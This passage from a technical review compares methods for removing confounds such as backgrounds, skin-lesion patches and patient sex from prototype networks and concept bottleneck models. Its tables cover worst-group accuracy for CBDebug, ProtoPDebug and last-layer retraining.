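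The participant had overlooked the seven prototypes that Proto-RSet left, and marking them would have removed them. ProtoPDebug does not guarantee that a marked prototype will be removed. Still, the comparison used one participant's feedback and one network per method, and the check would not have counted a wing prototype that also responds to a square beside the wing.

### How the backbone can keep using a confound

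The backbone can learn to encode a wing and a neighboring square in the same grid cell because each cell depends on a large area of the image. Removing the square prototype from the final layer leaves these mixed features in place.

A confound without an outline can affect even more prototypes. Sex, for example, changes how a chest X-ray looks in many places, so there is no patch to forbid and no single prototype to remove. Müller and Berens divided their network's last layer of features into one part meant for pleural effusion and another for sex. For each test image, they found the 30 images with the most similar effusion features and used their labels to predict the image's sex and diagnosis. This gave the right sex for 85% of images but the right diagnosis for only 68%, so the effusion features encoded sex more clearly than the disease.

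Their network had no prototypes. In a prototype network, a similar test on the activations instead of the backbone's features would show whether the information reaches the final layer, but not whether that layer uses it, so a tester would still need to check the predictions.

### Retraining with weights based on the marked prototypes

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* argues that removing the concepts tied to a confound is not enough. Concept bottleneck models first score an image for a set of understandable concepts, then predict the class from those scores. Prototype networks are one kind, with image patches as concepts. *Debugging Concept Bottlenecks through Intervention*, a workshop abstract on the same method, describes two cases in which removal fails. The concepts may be entangled, so that a remaining one still carries information about the confound,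 or incomplete, so that nothing useful is left to replace the removed ones.

The method, CBDebug, uses the marked prototypes to find out which training images contain the confound. It has four steps:

1. Record how strongly each marked prototype activates on every training image.
2. Shuffle the class labels among the images, which breaks the link between the confound and the class, and train a small classifier to tell shuffled pairs of activations and labels from real ones.
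3. Give each image the weight η/(1 − η), where η is the classifier's estimated probability that its pair comes from the shuffled data.
4. Paste patches of the confound into some of the images with low weights, keep their labels, and retrain the network on the weighted images.

For example, suppose that half the training images show waterbirds and half show landbirds, and that 95% of each type have a matching background. Waterbirds on water make up 47.5% of the real data, and waterbirds on land 2.5%. After shuffling, each combination makes up 25%. With a perfect estimate of η, a waterbird on water gets a weight of 25/47.5, or 0.53, and a waterbird on land gets 25/2.5, or 10. Each image of a waterbird on land therefore counts 19 times as much as one of a waterbird on water, so the background no longer predicts the bird in the weighted data.

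Six users marked confounded prototypes in PIP-Nets trained on Waterbirds and on MetaShift, another dataset with a known confound. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy after each kind of correction.

| Method | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Original PIP-Net | 71.9% | 52.4% |
| Remove the marked prototypes | 74.4% | 55.0% |
| Remove them and retrain on the same images | 72.5% | 53.3% |
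| ProtoPDebug | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% |

Removal alone helped slightly, and ordinary retraining undid most of the gain, probably because the background still helped predict the class in the training images. CBDebug did better, but its results varied by three to four points between sessions. It also left a large gap to average accuracy, which was 93.7% on Waterbirds and 82.3% on MetaShift, so some dependence on the confound probably remained.

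The study also tested Post-hoc CBM, which scores images for 10 to 30 concepts described in words. Removing the concepts that users marked lowered its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 25.8% to 13.9%, an example of what can happen when the set of concepts is incomplete. In another test, a language model chose which concepts to remove. After "forest" and "tree" were removed, ordinary retraining made "bamboo" one of the main concepts for landbirds. Retraining changed only the final layer, so the network must already have been able to detect bamboo.

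CBDebug treats a marked concept as a confound for every class, so it can't keep snow as evidence for "winter" while ignoring it for "wolf". It also depends on a person recognizing the confound in a prototype, which is unlikely if the confound is a patient's sex.

### Refitting the final layer on balanced images

Kirichenko and colleagues are more optimistic about the backbone. They argue that a confounded network usually learns the real features too, and that the main problem is the weights in its final layer. Their method, deep feature reweighting, replaces the final layer with one trained on a small set of images in which every combination of class and confound is equally common. On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, matching the best methods that retrain the whole network.

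The same approach could work for a prototype network, whose final layer is also linear. It could also let Proto-RSet remove a confound that had been useful for prediction, because a square no longer predicts the species on balanced images. Proto-RSet may have failed to remove the skin-lesion prototype because that confound was useful.

But the new final layer can only use features the network has already learned. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) states that the method depends on the network having learned both the real and the confounding features. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that a network can discard important features before its last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by selecting features from all layers. A prototype network restricts the choice further, because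 refitting can't recover the wing if no prototype has learned it.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had colored patches beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. To balance the data, the researchers pasted patches into malignant images.

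| Group | Accuracy before refitting | Accuracy after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, real patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The network found many more of the malignant lesions, but it also misclassified 22% of the benign lesions without patches, up from 6%. Refitting set 96% of the final layer's weights to zero. Among the features that kept a large weight, Le and colleagues found some that responded to the patch in images that had one and to the lesion in images that didn't. The final layer could not keep the lesion signal and drop the patch signal, because the same feature carried both. A wing prototype that responds to a square would cause the same problem.

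The table also suggests that pasted patches did not affect the network as real ones did. Before refitting, pasting a patch into a malignant image barely changed accuracy, although it should have made the network more likely to call the lesion benign. After refitting, accuracy in both classes was higher with a patch than without one. The new final layer may have learned to distinguish the pasted patches, which appeared only in malignant images, from the real ones in benign images. If so, balancing the data created a new confound.

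Later studies show that refitting helps in other settings but often leaves large errors. The last three results in the table come from giving more weight to rare combinations instead of selecting a balanced set. Nadir and colleagues used a few examples labeled by an expert to estimate which images contained the confound.

| Study | Images and confound | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
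| Kirichenko and colleagues | Birds, background | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| Le and colleagues | Skin lesions, colored patches | 64.4% | 77.7% |
| *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Post-hoc CBM) | Birds, background | 25.8% | 55.6% |
| Nadir and colleagues | Chest X-rays, support devices | 35.6% | 71.0% |
| Nadir and colleagues | Skin lesions, rulers | 0% | 58.6% |

The results also depend on the backbone. Nadir and colleagues got their results with a backbone pretrained on medical images. When they tried deep feature reweighting with one pretrained on everyday photographs, worst-group accuracy was only 58.6% on the X-rays and 26.9% on the skin lesions. They also labeled the confounds differently in that test, so the backbone may not explain the whole difference.

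Müller and Berens examined how balancing affects the features themselves. They trained the whole network on balanced data, showing it the rare combinations more often, so the backbone could change too. They also combined balancing with a penalty on statistical dependence between the features for the disease and those for the confound. Besides the X-rays, they used retinal scans in which the confound was a filter that weakened certain fine patterns across the whole image.

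| Images | Training | AUROC with the correlation reversed | Confound predicted correctly from the disease features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Ordinary | 0.46 | 85% |
| Chest X-rays | Balanced | 0.84 | 67% |
| Chest X-rays | Balanced, with penalty | 0.85 | 54% |
| Retinal scans | Ordinary | 0.74 | 84% |
| Retinal scans | Balanced | 0.90 | 80% |
| Retinal scans | Balanced, with penalty | 0.98 | 55% |

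Guessing would predict the confound correctly half the time, so the penalty removed nearly all the information about it that this test could detect, while balancing alone left much more. On the X-rays, the extra information made almost no difference to the AUROC, so a network can encode a confound without relying on it much. But the information would still be available if someone later retrained the final layer on confounded images or drew new prototypes from the same features.
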